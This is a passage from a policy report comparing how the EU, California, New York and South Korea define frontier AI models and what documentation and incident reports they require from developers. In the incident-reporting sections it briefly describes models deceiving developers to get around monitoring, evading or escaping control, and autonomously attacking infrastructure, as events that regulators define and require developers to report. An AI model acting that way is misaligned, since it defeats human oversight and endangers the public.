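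Under the recommendation, both models should take the test, but only K should have the full duties. The EU currently puts both in its upper tier, while California, New York and South Korea cover neither.

The EU could keep its filter. The European Commission could add the hacking test to its benchmarks by delegated act, and K's status would not change. L is more difficult because its developer has the full duties as soon as the model crosses 10^25. The developer would have to give the Commission the model's test score, ask for an exemption and comply while it waited. The Commission could revise its guidelines to treat a low score as strong evidence for an exemption, but it could hardly promise one, since a model that is poor at hacking might still help someone make a biological weapon. If the EU wanted the duties to apply only after the test, Parliament and the Council would have to amend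 the Act.

South Korea could lower its filter by replacing 10^26 with 10^25 in the decree. The ministry could then try to use the test to interpret the Act's other conditions, that a model must use state-of-the-art technology and could have a widespread and significant impact. K would probably meet them and L would not. But a developer has no safety duties until its model meets all the conditions, so those rules would not require it to take the test, and a developer that suspected its model would score 70 could choose not to. To make the test mandatory, South Korea would probably need a new duty in the Act, which only the National Assembly can add.

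In California, the Department of Technology could recommend lowering the threshold and requiring the test in its report due by 1 January 2028. The legislature would then have to enact both changes. SB 53 currently lets developers choose their own assessments. AB 1, one of the bills introduced for 2027, would lower the threshold to 10^25, so California might adopt the lower threshold before the OECD makes any recommendation.

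New York would also need a new law. In the meantime its office could ask covered developers to publish their scores on the hacking test, but K's developer would not have to answer because it has no model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

South Korea and the EU could therefore carry out part of the recommendation, but not all of it, without new legislation. The test is the main difficulty, since all four jurisdictions already use compute thresholds. The OECD would help governments see which of their laws had to change if it recommended the duty to test at 10^25 separately from the duties that follow a high score.

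### What stands in the way

Governments would first have to agree on the recommendation. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, and the OECD normally adopts them by consensus, although a member can abstain. A government that disliked the 10^25 threshold might insist on vaguer wording, such as a threshold that "reflects the most advanced models". The EU, California and South Korea could all claim to meet that already, without changing anything.

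The United States is a particular problem because the federal government represents it at the OECD, while the rules are in state law. Federal officials could agree to a threshold that California ignores, or block one that California would have adopted. If Congress adopted its own threshold, that threshold would usually prevail over an OECD one in California's yearly review, because the review must generally follow federal definitions but only consider international standards.

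China is not a member of the OECD, although its companies develop many advanced models. Its absence matters less for coverage in Europe, where the EU's duties also apply to foreign providers, than for models that Chinese companies use only at home. OECD work has reached China before through the G20, which in June 2019 endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. But those principles are broad statements about fairness, transparency and safety, so China could endorse them without regulating any particular model.

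These obstacles make a binding worldwide threshold very unlikely. A recommendation could still help officials who already want to change their rules and need a figure they can defend. But the split over compute in the OECD's survey suggests that even a well-informed group would struggle to agree on a number.

### Other places to agree

| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces | What it could best contribute |
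|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies, including the United States and South Korea, with the EU also taking part | Non-binding recommendations and guidance | Common definitions and criteria for choosing thresholds |
| G7 | Seven large economies and the EU, but not South Korea or China | Political commitments and voluntary codes | A decision to start the work |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, the EU, South Korea and Kenya, but not China | Joint research and testing exercises | A shared capability test |
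| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | National standards bodies, including those of the United States, European countries, South Korea and China | Voluntary technical standards | A method for counting compute |

The G7 is small enough to move quickly, and it produced the Hiroshima code of conduct in about five months. But it has little technical staff of its own and relies on the OECD to run the code's reporting framework. The two could divide work on thresholds the same way, with G7 leaders requesting a proposal and the OECD drafting it. South Korea, which belongs to the OECD but not the G7, would then have a say in the proposal only after the G7 had requested it.

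The network of AI safety institutes, formed in November 2024, is better placed to develop the test. Its members include bodies that evaluate advanced models, and they have run joint exercises to check whether their results match. But the network cannot impose legal duties, and a government may be reluctant to share a realistic hacking test with every other member.

Standards bodies have the widest membership of the four, and both American and Chinese experts work on AI standards at ISO and IEC. They often take about three years to produce a standard, so a compute threshold could be out of date by the time it is published. The delay would matter much less for a method of counting compute. Such a method could specify whether to include the compute used for synthetic data, discarded samples and training a parent model, and how much error to allow.

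A counting method would also be the easiest part for governments to adopt. The European Commission could put it in its guidelines, and South Korea could put it in the notice it is drafting. A developer in California could voluntarily follow it on points that SB 53 doesn't address, such as synthetic data, although a court would still make the final decision on whether its model was covered.

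## What must developers document once a model is covered?

Once a law covers a model, its developer must write documentation for several readers. The EU relies mainly on confidential records for regulators and downstream developers, plus a public summary of the training data. California and New York rely more on documents that developers publish on their own websites. South Korea requires developers to report to the government, but in August 2026 it was still working out how they should do so.

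### Four documents for every EU model

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of GPAI models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, information for downstream developers, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of most open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary.

The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI*, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents. The provider has to describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and explain the main design choices. It also has to record where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, how much compute and time the training took, and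 how much energy the model consumed. The annex applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small company with a modest model can reasonably write less.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the contents of a shorter document for downstream developers. The document covers much of the same general description and adds practical details, such as the maximum length of an input and the software versions the model needs. It does not have to include compute or energy use. It is meant to help downstream developers understand the model well enough to build products on it and meet their own duties under the Act. The provider can protect trade secrets, but a downstream developer that thinks it has received too little information can complain to the European Commission.

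The copyright policy explains how the provider complies with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must detect and respect rights holders' statements that they do not want their work used for text and data mining. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds more specific commitments. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories commit to collect only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web, take steps to stop the model from producing infringing output, and give copyright holders a contact point for complaints. Article 53 does not require providers to publish the policy.

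The summary of training content is the only one of the four documents that the Act requires every provider to publish. It must follow a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The provider identifies itself and the model, gives a broad range for the amount of data, and describes its sources under headings such as public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. It also explains how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. The summary is due when the model goes on the market. If the provider trains the model on more data, it must update the summary, normally every six months.

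For data the provider crawled from the web, the template requires a list of the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. A provider that crawled two million domains would list 200,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so a small provider with the same crawl would list only 1,000. A newspaper can use the list to check whether its site was a major source, but a novelist usually cannot find out whether a particular book was in the data.

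### The Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice is the EU's most detailed guide to these duties. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate way to meet its duties. Signatories in 2025 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

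The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the transparency chapter, combines Annexes XI and XII in one document. Boxes beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. Downstream developers should receive their information without asking, but regulators have to request theirs, and the AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose of each request.

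The three readers often get the same fact at different levels of precision. Suppose a provider has trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The form would give each reader the following:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
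| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

Exact figures could help a competitor work out how the provider trained its model, which is presumably why the form limits who sees them. But downstream developers don't get the original training compute, which they may need to apply the EU's one-third rule for modified models. They can't calculate it from parameter and token counts either, because they get only a range for parameters and nothing for tokens.

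In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to giving downstream developers, on request, any additional information they need to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The compute figure seems to qualify, though the provider might withhold it as a trade secret.

Several fields cover the training data. The provider ticks boxes for its sources, then describes how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and what it did to detect unsuitable material such as child sexual abuse images or unlawfully processed personal data. Another field covers methods of dealing with bias. Only the sources, types of data and cleaning methods go to downstream developers, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on the model does not automatically learn how the provider checked the data for bias.

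The provider also has to describe how it measured compute and energy. The European Commission can set a binding method through a delegated act, so that figures from different providers are comparable. Until it does, each provider explains its own method. In a separate field for the compute needed to use the model, the provider picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports how many operations it takes. These figures are hard to compare because providers can pick different tasks.

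The form has no field for test results. The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires technical documentation to include "the results of its evaluation", but the part of Annex XI that applies to all models does not list them. A provider in the ordinary tier could therefore complete every field without recording how well its model performs. A cautious provider would attach its results anyway, since the Act takes precedence over the form.

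The form is fairly short, with recommended lengths for written answers that add up to about 3,000 words, including 400 for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices. The provider must complete the documentation by the time it puts the model on the market and revise it when the facts change. It must keep old versions until ten years after the model's release so that a regulator can check what the provider knew at the time.

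### The safety framework for systemic-risk models

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The technical documentation for these models must describe the evaluations and their results, any measures for adversarial testing and, where applicable, how the software components around the model fit together.

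The Code's safety and security chapter turns these duties into two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers how the company manages risk across its models, and the Model Report applies that framework to a particular model.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in their framework, based on what a model can do, and to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached, and explain who in the company is responsible for the risks. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people on a large scale, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear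 weapons.

A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Since notification can happen before training ends, the framework may be due months before the release. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must also review the framework at least once a year, or earlier if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the framework is inadequate. For each new version, it must list the changes and the reasons for them.

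### The Model Report

The Model Report must explain in detail why the provider considers the model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The supporting evidence includes the results of all relevant evaluations, how the provider ran and scored them, and how risky the model would be with and without its safeguards. The provider must describe those safeguards, their limitations, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also supply the system prompt, the principles the model is supposed to follow, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

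For each relevant evaluation, the provider includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers entered and how the model responded. These can show a regulator why the model got its score. If a model scored 10% on a hacking test, for instance, the examples might show whether it lacked the necessary skill or refused to take part. A model that refused might still be able to do the tasks if someone removed its safeguards. Five examples will not always be enough to tell the difference, and the AI Office can ask for more.

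The report must also outline how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ. This information is commercially sensitive, but it gives the AI Office some warning of new abilities, which documents about finished models would not.

A provider normally sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report with the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes to the risks. Providers must update the Model Report when something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. They must also send an update at least every six months for each of their most capable models, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies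 as similarly safe to one the provider has already assessed.

The public may see much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. A provider could argue that publication is unnecessary for a particular model, and outsiders would have trouble disputing this without seeing the full report.

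The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. If 15 providers each updated one report every six months, the AI Office would receive 30 updates a year, in addition to reports on new models. With 60 providers, it would receive 120. The quality of its checks would then depend heavily on how many staff it could hire. The Code reduces the work a little by letting providers cover closely related models in one report and letting smaller companies give less detail.

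### Incident reports in the EU

The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A signatory has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. It must also report if it only reasonably suspects that the model was a cause.

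The initial report covers what happened, when, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. While the incident continues, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, with an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. The company keeps these records for at least five years.

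The European Commission has published a template for serious-incident reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A common template should make the reports easier for the AI Office to compare, although a company may not know enough about how customers used its model to fill in every part.

### California: duties of every frontier developer

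SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The transparency report is due by the time the developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

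A developer could fit this information on one page. The developer does not have to disclose the model's parameter count, compute or training data, so outsiders cannot use the report to check whether the model passed the law's compute threshold. Many developers already publish a longer system card or model card, and the law accepts either if it contains the required items.

A separate California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to train it. Unlike SB 53, it has no compute threshold, so it applies to many developers whose models are far from the frontier.

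A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the office's reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend its report later but does not have to send the root-cause analysis that the EU's Code requires.

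Few events count as critical safety incidents. The categories are:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

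A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The deception category is unusual because it requires no actual harm. A developer still has to judge whether the deception materially increased the risk, and perhaps nobody outside the company will know that it happened.

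Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that combines information about the incidents without identifying companies.

### California: additional duties of large developers

A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. It covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

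The developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. These duties give the framework some legal force, but they also give companies a reason to write it vaguely, because a promise to carry out "appropriate testing" is harder to break than a promise to test every model for 200 hours. The law sets no minimum level of safety that would prevent such vagueness.

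In its transparency report, a large developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. A company can redact trade secrets or information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

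Large developers report separately on internal use because a company may rely on a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing, they send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, and the law does not specify how detailed they must be.

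California's legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because voluntary reports were inconsistent. SB 53 makes the reports mandatory and standardises their topics, but it has no equivalent of the EU's form. Two companies can comply while using different tests and scoring methods, so readers cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act requires almost the same documents as California from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording of the framework duty differs slightly, though. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail"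 how it "handles" each one. A very general framework may therefore need more detail for New York, but a detailed one could probably satisfy both states.

The biggest difference between New York's and California's reporting rules is speed. A frontier developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so the developer cannot delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. The rule for imminent danger and the four items in the report are the same as California's.

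The table applies the three sets of deadlines to hypothetical incidents, assuming each model is covered and its provider has signed the EU's Code.

| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks a power grid on its own, permanently disabling part of it and causing $2 billion in property damage | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model seriously breaches another company's systems but hurts nobody | 5 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
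| A developer loses control of a model, which causes a death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| An incident creates an imminent risk of death | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

New York sets a shorter reporting deadline than the EU when someone dies, but the EU covers more kinds of incident. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the incidents in the second row. The Code covers a model throughout development as well as after release, so a signatory would probably have had to report a similar breach to the AI Office even if the model was still in internal testing.

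New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they must renew it every two years, whenever the model's ownership changes, and after certain other material changes. They must also pay a share of the costs. California has no such filing, so a company that already complies there would have to prepare this document from scratch.

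New York can share incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments with other government bodies. The shared copies are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The public will therefore learn about most incidents only if the developer, the victims or the press disclose them.

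Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law affecting developers, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

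### South Korea

The AI Basic Act requires developers of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's lifecycle, and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science minister. A large foreign company without an office in South Korea does this through a local representative.

The Act does not specify headings or a level of detail for these results. It leaves the method of submission to a ministry notice, which was still a draft in August 2026. The Act also does not require developers to publish the results or set a deadline for reporting individual incidents. A developer could reasonably start from the risk assessment it wrote for California or the EU, but it may have to rearrange the material once the ministry settles the details.

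The Act has separate documentation duties for high-impact AI, such as systems used in healthcare or lending. Companies that offer these systems must keep records of their safety measures. As far as is technically possible, they must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. These duties depend on how a company uses the AI, so the developer of a general-purpose model does not have them merely because the model was trained with a very large amount of compute.

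### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's voluntary Hiroshima Code of Conduct calls on developers to publish reports on the capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses of their advanced AI systems. It also encourages them to share information about incidents and disclose their risk-management policies. The OECD runs a reporting framework that lets companies explain publicly how they follow the code.

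The framework began operating in February 2025 and is now in version 2.0. Its original questionnaire had seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting information
- transparency about advanced AI systems
- governance and incident management
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- using AI to benefit people and society

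Twenty organisations had taken part when the OECD reviewed the first round of responses in September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Most of the questions are about a company's general practices, and companies answer in prose. A company might explain that it tests models for cyber risks before release, without giving the results for any particular model. The responses are public and follow the same headings, so a reader can compare what companies claim to do. But the OECD does not audit them, and a company that gives weak answers or none faces no penalty. The responses are most useful as an introduction to a company's policies, which a reader can check against its system cards and safety framework.

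### Required information by type

The table shows the main requirements as of early December 2026, including New York's, which start in January 2027. "Confidential" means the information goes to a regulator, with no general duty to publish it. The systemic-risk column follows the Code of Practice and lists only the requirements that tier adds.

| Information | EU, every GPAI model | EU, systemic-risk tier | California and New York | South Korea, high-performance AI | Hiroshima framework (voluntary) |
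|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public summary; more detail for regulators (confidential) and some for downstream developers | High-level description in the Model Report (confidential) | Not in the frontier laws; public summary under California's AB 2013 | No specific duty in the Act | General data practices (public) |
| Compute | Total, method and energy use (confidential) | Estimate when notifying the Commission (confidential) | Not required | No specific duty in the Act | No set figure |
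| Capabilities | Intended uses and technical limits, for regulators and downstream developers | High-level description in the Model Report (confidential) | Intended uses, languages and output types (public) | Only as part of the risk assessment (no duty to publish) | How the company reports capabilities and limits (public) |
| Evaluations | Results required by Article 53, but with no field in the form (confidential) | Full results, methods and sample outputs (confidential; public summary if necessary) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers only (public) | Results of risk assessment (no duty to publish) | General methods (public) |
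| Safeguards | Use policy and checks on training data, mainly for regulators | Safety and security measures and their limits (confidential; public summary if necessary) | Safety framework, from large developers only (public, with redactions) | Measures to reduce risk (no duty to publish) | General practices (public) |
| Incidents | Not required | Initial report in 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report (confidential) | Report in 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if danger is imminent (confidential) | Monitoring and response system; no deadline in the Act for individual reports | How the company handles incidents (public) |

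## Would a common definition make documentation requirements more alike?

If jurisdictions shared a definition, more of them would require documentation for the same models, which would help readers compare those models. But the requirements themselves would change much less. New York's original frontier law used the same compute threshold as California's but required different documents. The two states' requirements became similar only when New York copied California's text.

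### The Partnership on AI's comparison

Howell and Ifayemi compared eight frameworks in an October 2024 Partnership on AI report. Four were international: the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe convention, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. The others were the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110, the British government's policy papers, and a voluntary risk-management guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Howell and Ifayemi read the texts, consulted experts from companies, universities and civil society, and tried out their early ideas at an online workshop. They kept the sample small to compare the frameworks in detail, and acknowledged that a fairly small group of countries, mainly in the Global North, had written most of them.

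They found that the frameworks largely agreed on what developers should document: the model's architecture, training data, capabilities, test results and appropriate uses. The most common types of document were technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports. But few frameworks explained what these documents should contain. The Hiroshima code, for instance, recommends transparency reports with "meaningful information" but doesn't explain what that means.

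Howell and Ifayemi saw no serious conflict between the requirements yet, partly because they were too vague to conflict. They expected problems once governments added detail. Some of the people they consulted also worried about conflicts with other laws. For example, a duty to document personal data might clash with privacy rules that require companies to keep as little of it as possible, though others disagreed.

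The EU and California have since added much of the missing detail. Their requirements now differ in many ways, but a developer can still meet both by writing more documents. Howell and Ifayemi predicted that such differences were more likely than a direct contradiction.

### From shared coverage to shared documents

They recommended that governments cooperate on thresholds, including through the OECD's project on the subject. They thought the OECD was well placed to lead because it had many members, had recently merged with the Global Partnership on AI, and was already working on the Hiroshima process. Their argument has roughly three steps:

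1. What a developer must do about a model, and therefore what it must document, depends on the model's capabilities and on the risks the framework addresses.
2. With a common definition and threshold, different frameworks would cover models with the same capabilities and risks.
3. Their requirements, including those for documentation, would therefore become more alike.

Howell and Ifayemi add that most frameworks require information about testing, so common thresholds would also make that information more comparable.

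The paper's summary says that agreement on coverage "should flow through to greater alignment", but its detailed discussion says only that it "may". The weaker wording fits the argument better, because the paper describes even the link between capabilities and safety measures as only likely.

The main weakness is in the second step. A threshold determines which models are covered, but not which of their risks a government cares about. The same model might reproduce copyrighted text, give biased advice about job applicants and help someone carry out a cyberattack. Two governments that both cover it could worry about different risks and ask for different documents. Howell and Ifayemi themselves observe that thresholds differ partly because frameworks focus on different risks. If governments also agreed on the risks, their documentation requirements would probably converge, but they could agree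 on the risks and still keep different thresholds.

### California and New York

California and New York now define frontier models in almost the same words, and their documentation requirements are almost the same too. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, compared the duties one by one, using the text of New York's amendment before the governor signed it. Both laws require safety frameworks to cover the same topics. Their requirements for transparency reports also match, except that California encourages developers to follow industry best practice and New York does not.

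The remaining differences have little to do with which models are covered. New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, and it requires large developers to register. New York also requires a privately held developer to list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, which California does not.

This is weaker evidence for Howell and Ifayemi's argument than it looks, because of how the laws became similar. New York's original law already had the threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it required a safety protocol with different contents from California's and a yearly independent audit, with a redacted version of the auditor's report made public, according to Cooley. California required no audit but did require a transparency report, which New York's original law did not.

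The 2026 amendment changed New York's definitions and duties at the same time, using California's wording for both. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's laws. Legislators copied both parts, so the shared definition did not cause the duties to converge. New York's original definition also had cost and distillation tests that California's lacked, which makes the comparison an imperfect guide to the effect of a common definition. But those tests do not explain why only one state sought an audit.

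Illinois based its 2026 law on California's and New York's but added requirements, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). One of them is a mandatory third-party evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. The states are regulating much the same kind of model but still disagree about whether an outsider must evaluate it. New York's and California's requirements could also diverge again, because New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements and California's agencies have no similar power.

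### What a developer can reuse in the EU and California

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is in the EU's upper tier, and the company has the full duties of a large frontier developer in California. The table shows how much of its EU documentation it could reuse, assuming it follows the EU's Code of Practice.

| EU document | Closest document in California | What the company could reuse |
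|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Safety framework | Most of the text, with redactions |
| Model Report | Transparency report | Summaries of the risk assessments and outside evaluations |
| Technical documentation | Transparency report | A few basic facts, such as intended uses |
| Information for downstream developers | Transparency report | Intended uses and types of output |
| Training-content summary | Data summary under AB 2013 | Descriptions of data sources, but not the list of web domains |
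| Copyright policy | None | Nothing |
| Serious-incident report | Critical safety incident report | The basic facts, if the incident qualifies in both places |

The safety framework is the easiest to reuse, because the EU's more detailed version covers most of what California requires. But METR finds that SB 53 and the EU's Code cover somewhat different catastrophic risks, and the EU's list includes large-scale manipulation, which California's definition doesn't cover. A large developer might also send the EU's AI Office a precise version and publish a vaguer one for Californians, because California can fine it for breaking the framework it publishes.

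A lawyer could not simply copy the EU's training-content summary into a Californian document, because AB 2013 does not use the EU's template. Changing the frontier threshold would not help, because neither document depends on it.

*Compliance in a global AI market*, by the law firm Freshfields, also finds that the two regimes overlap in transparency, governance and incident reporting. The overlap is greatest for documents about severe risks, which both laws address, and smallest for documents that serve copyright holders and downstream developers, whom California's frontier law was not designed to help.

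### Similar questions about different models

If common coverage were necessary for similar documentation, frameworks that cover different models should ask for different things. They often don't. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, compared six policies with a list of 100 pieces of information that a developer could disclose. They counted how many of the 100 each policy required or recommended, as the policies stood in early 2024:

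| Policy | Models or systems covered | Data, labour and compute | The model itself | Distribution and use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | GPAI models | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| Proposed US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 Hiroshima code | The most advanced AI systems | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
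| Canada's voluntary code | Generative AI with general-purpose abilities | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House voluntary commitments | New models more powerful than existing ones | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Despite their different coverage, five of the six policies asked developers to describe a model's limitations and the steps they had taken to reduce its risks. Four asked for a description of its capabilities.

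Some of these figures do support Howell and Ifayemi. The three policies aimed at the most powerful models have no questions about data, labour or compute and focus on the model itself. But the two policies with the most questions about those resources cover models based on unrelated criteria, one on generality and the other on the number of users or outputs.

A likelier explanation is that a government's purpose influences both which models it covers and what it asks about them. A government that fears AI-assisted weapons has reason to choose a high threshold and ask about dangerous capabilities, while one that cares about copyright or discrimination has reason to cover more models and ask about data. If a government changed its threshold to match another country's but kept its purpose, it would probably keep asking the same questions. The six policies fit this explanation better than the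 idea that coverage determines documentation, but six are too few to prove it.

CSIS found a similar pattern in nine frameworks, including state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The frameworks differ in which models and risks they cover, but all nine call for developers to assess risks, reduce them, write a safety framework and publish at least part of it.

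CSIS attributes this partly to governments and companies influencing each other, with the bills that passed staying close to what companies already did. The dates fit this explanation. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) were all written before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Legislators were therefore requiring a document that leading companies already produced. Companies may also have written their frameworks with future laws in mind.

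### The documents for models A, B and C

The three invented models introduced earlier show what a common threshold would change. Model A took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its developer has revenue of $20 million. The figures are 4 × 10^25 FLOP and $2 billion for B, and 3 × 10^26 FLOP and $200 million for C. Assume that all three developers follow the EU's Code where it applies and that New York's law is in force. Leaving aside incident reports, they must prepare the following documents:

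| Model | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Technical documentation, information for downstream developers, copyright policy, training-content summary | Data summary under AB 2013 | None |
| B | The same as A, plus a notification to the Commission, a safety framework and a Model Report | Data summary under AB 2013 | None |
| C | The same as B | Data summary under AB 2013, basic transparency report | Basic transparency report |

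The developers of B and C must also report serious incidents in the EU, and C's developer must report critical safety incidents in both states.

Suppose California and New York lower their threshold to 10^25 and no other law changes. A is unaffected because it is still below the threshold. C is also unaffected because it was already covered and its developer still has too little revenue for the full duties.

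Only B changes. Its developer immediately becomes a large frontier developer and owes these extra documents, as well as incident reports:

| State | New documents for B |
|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, transparency report with summaries of risk assessments, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | The same three, plus a disclosure statement |

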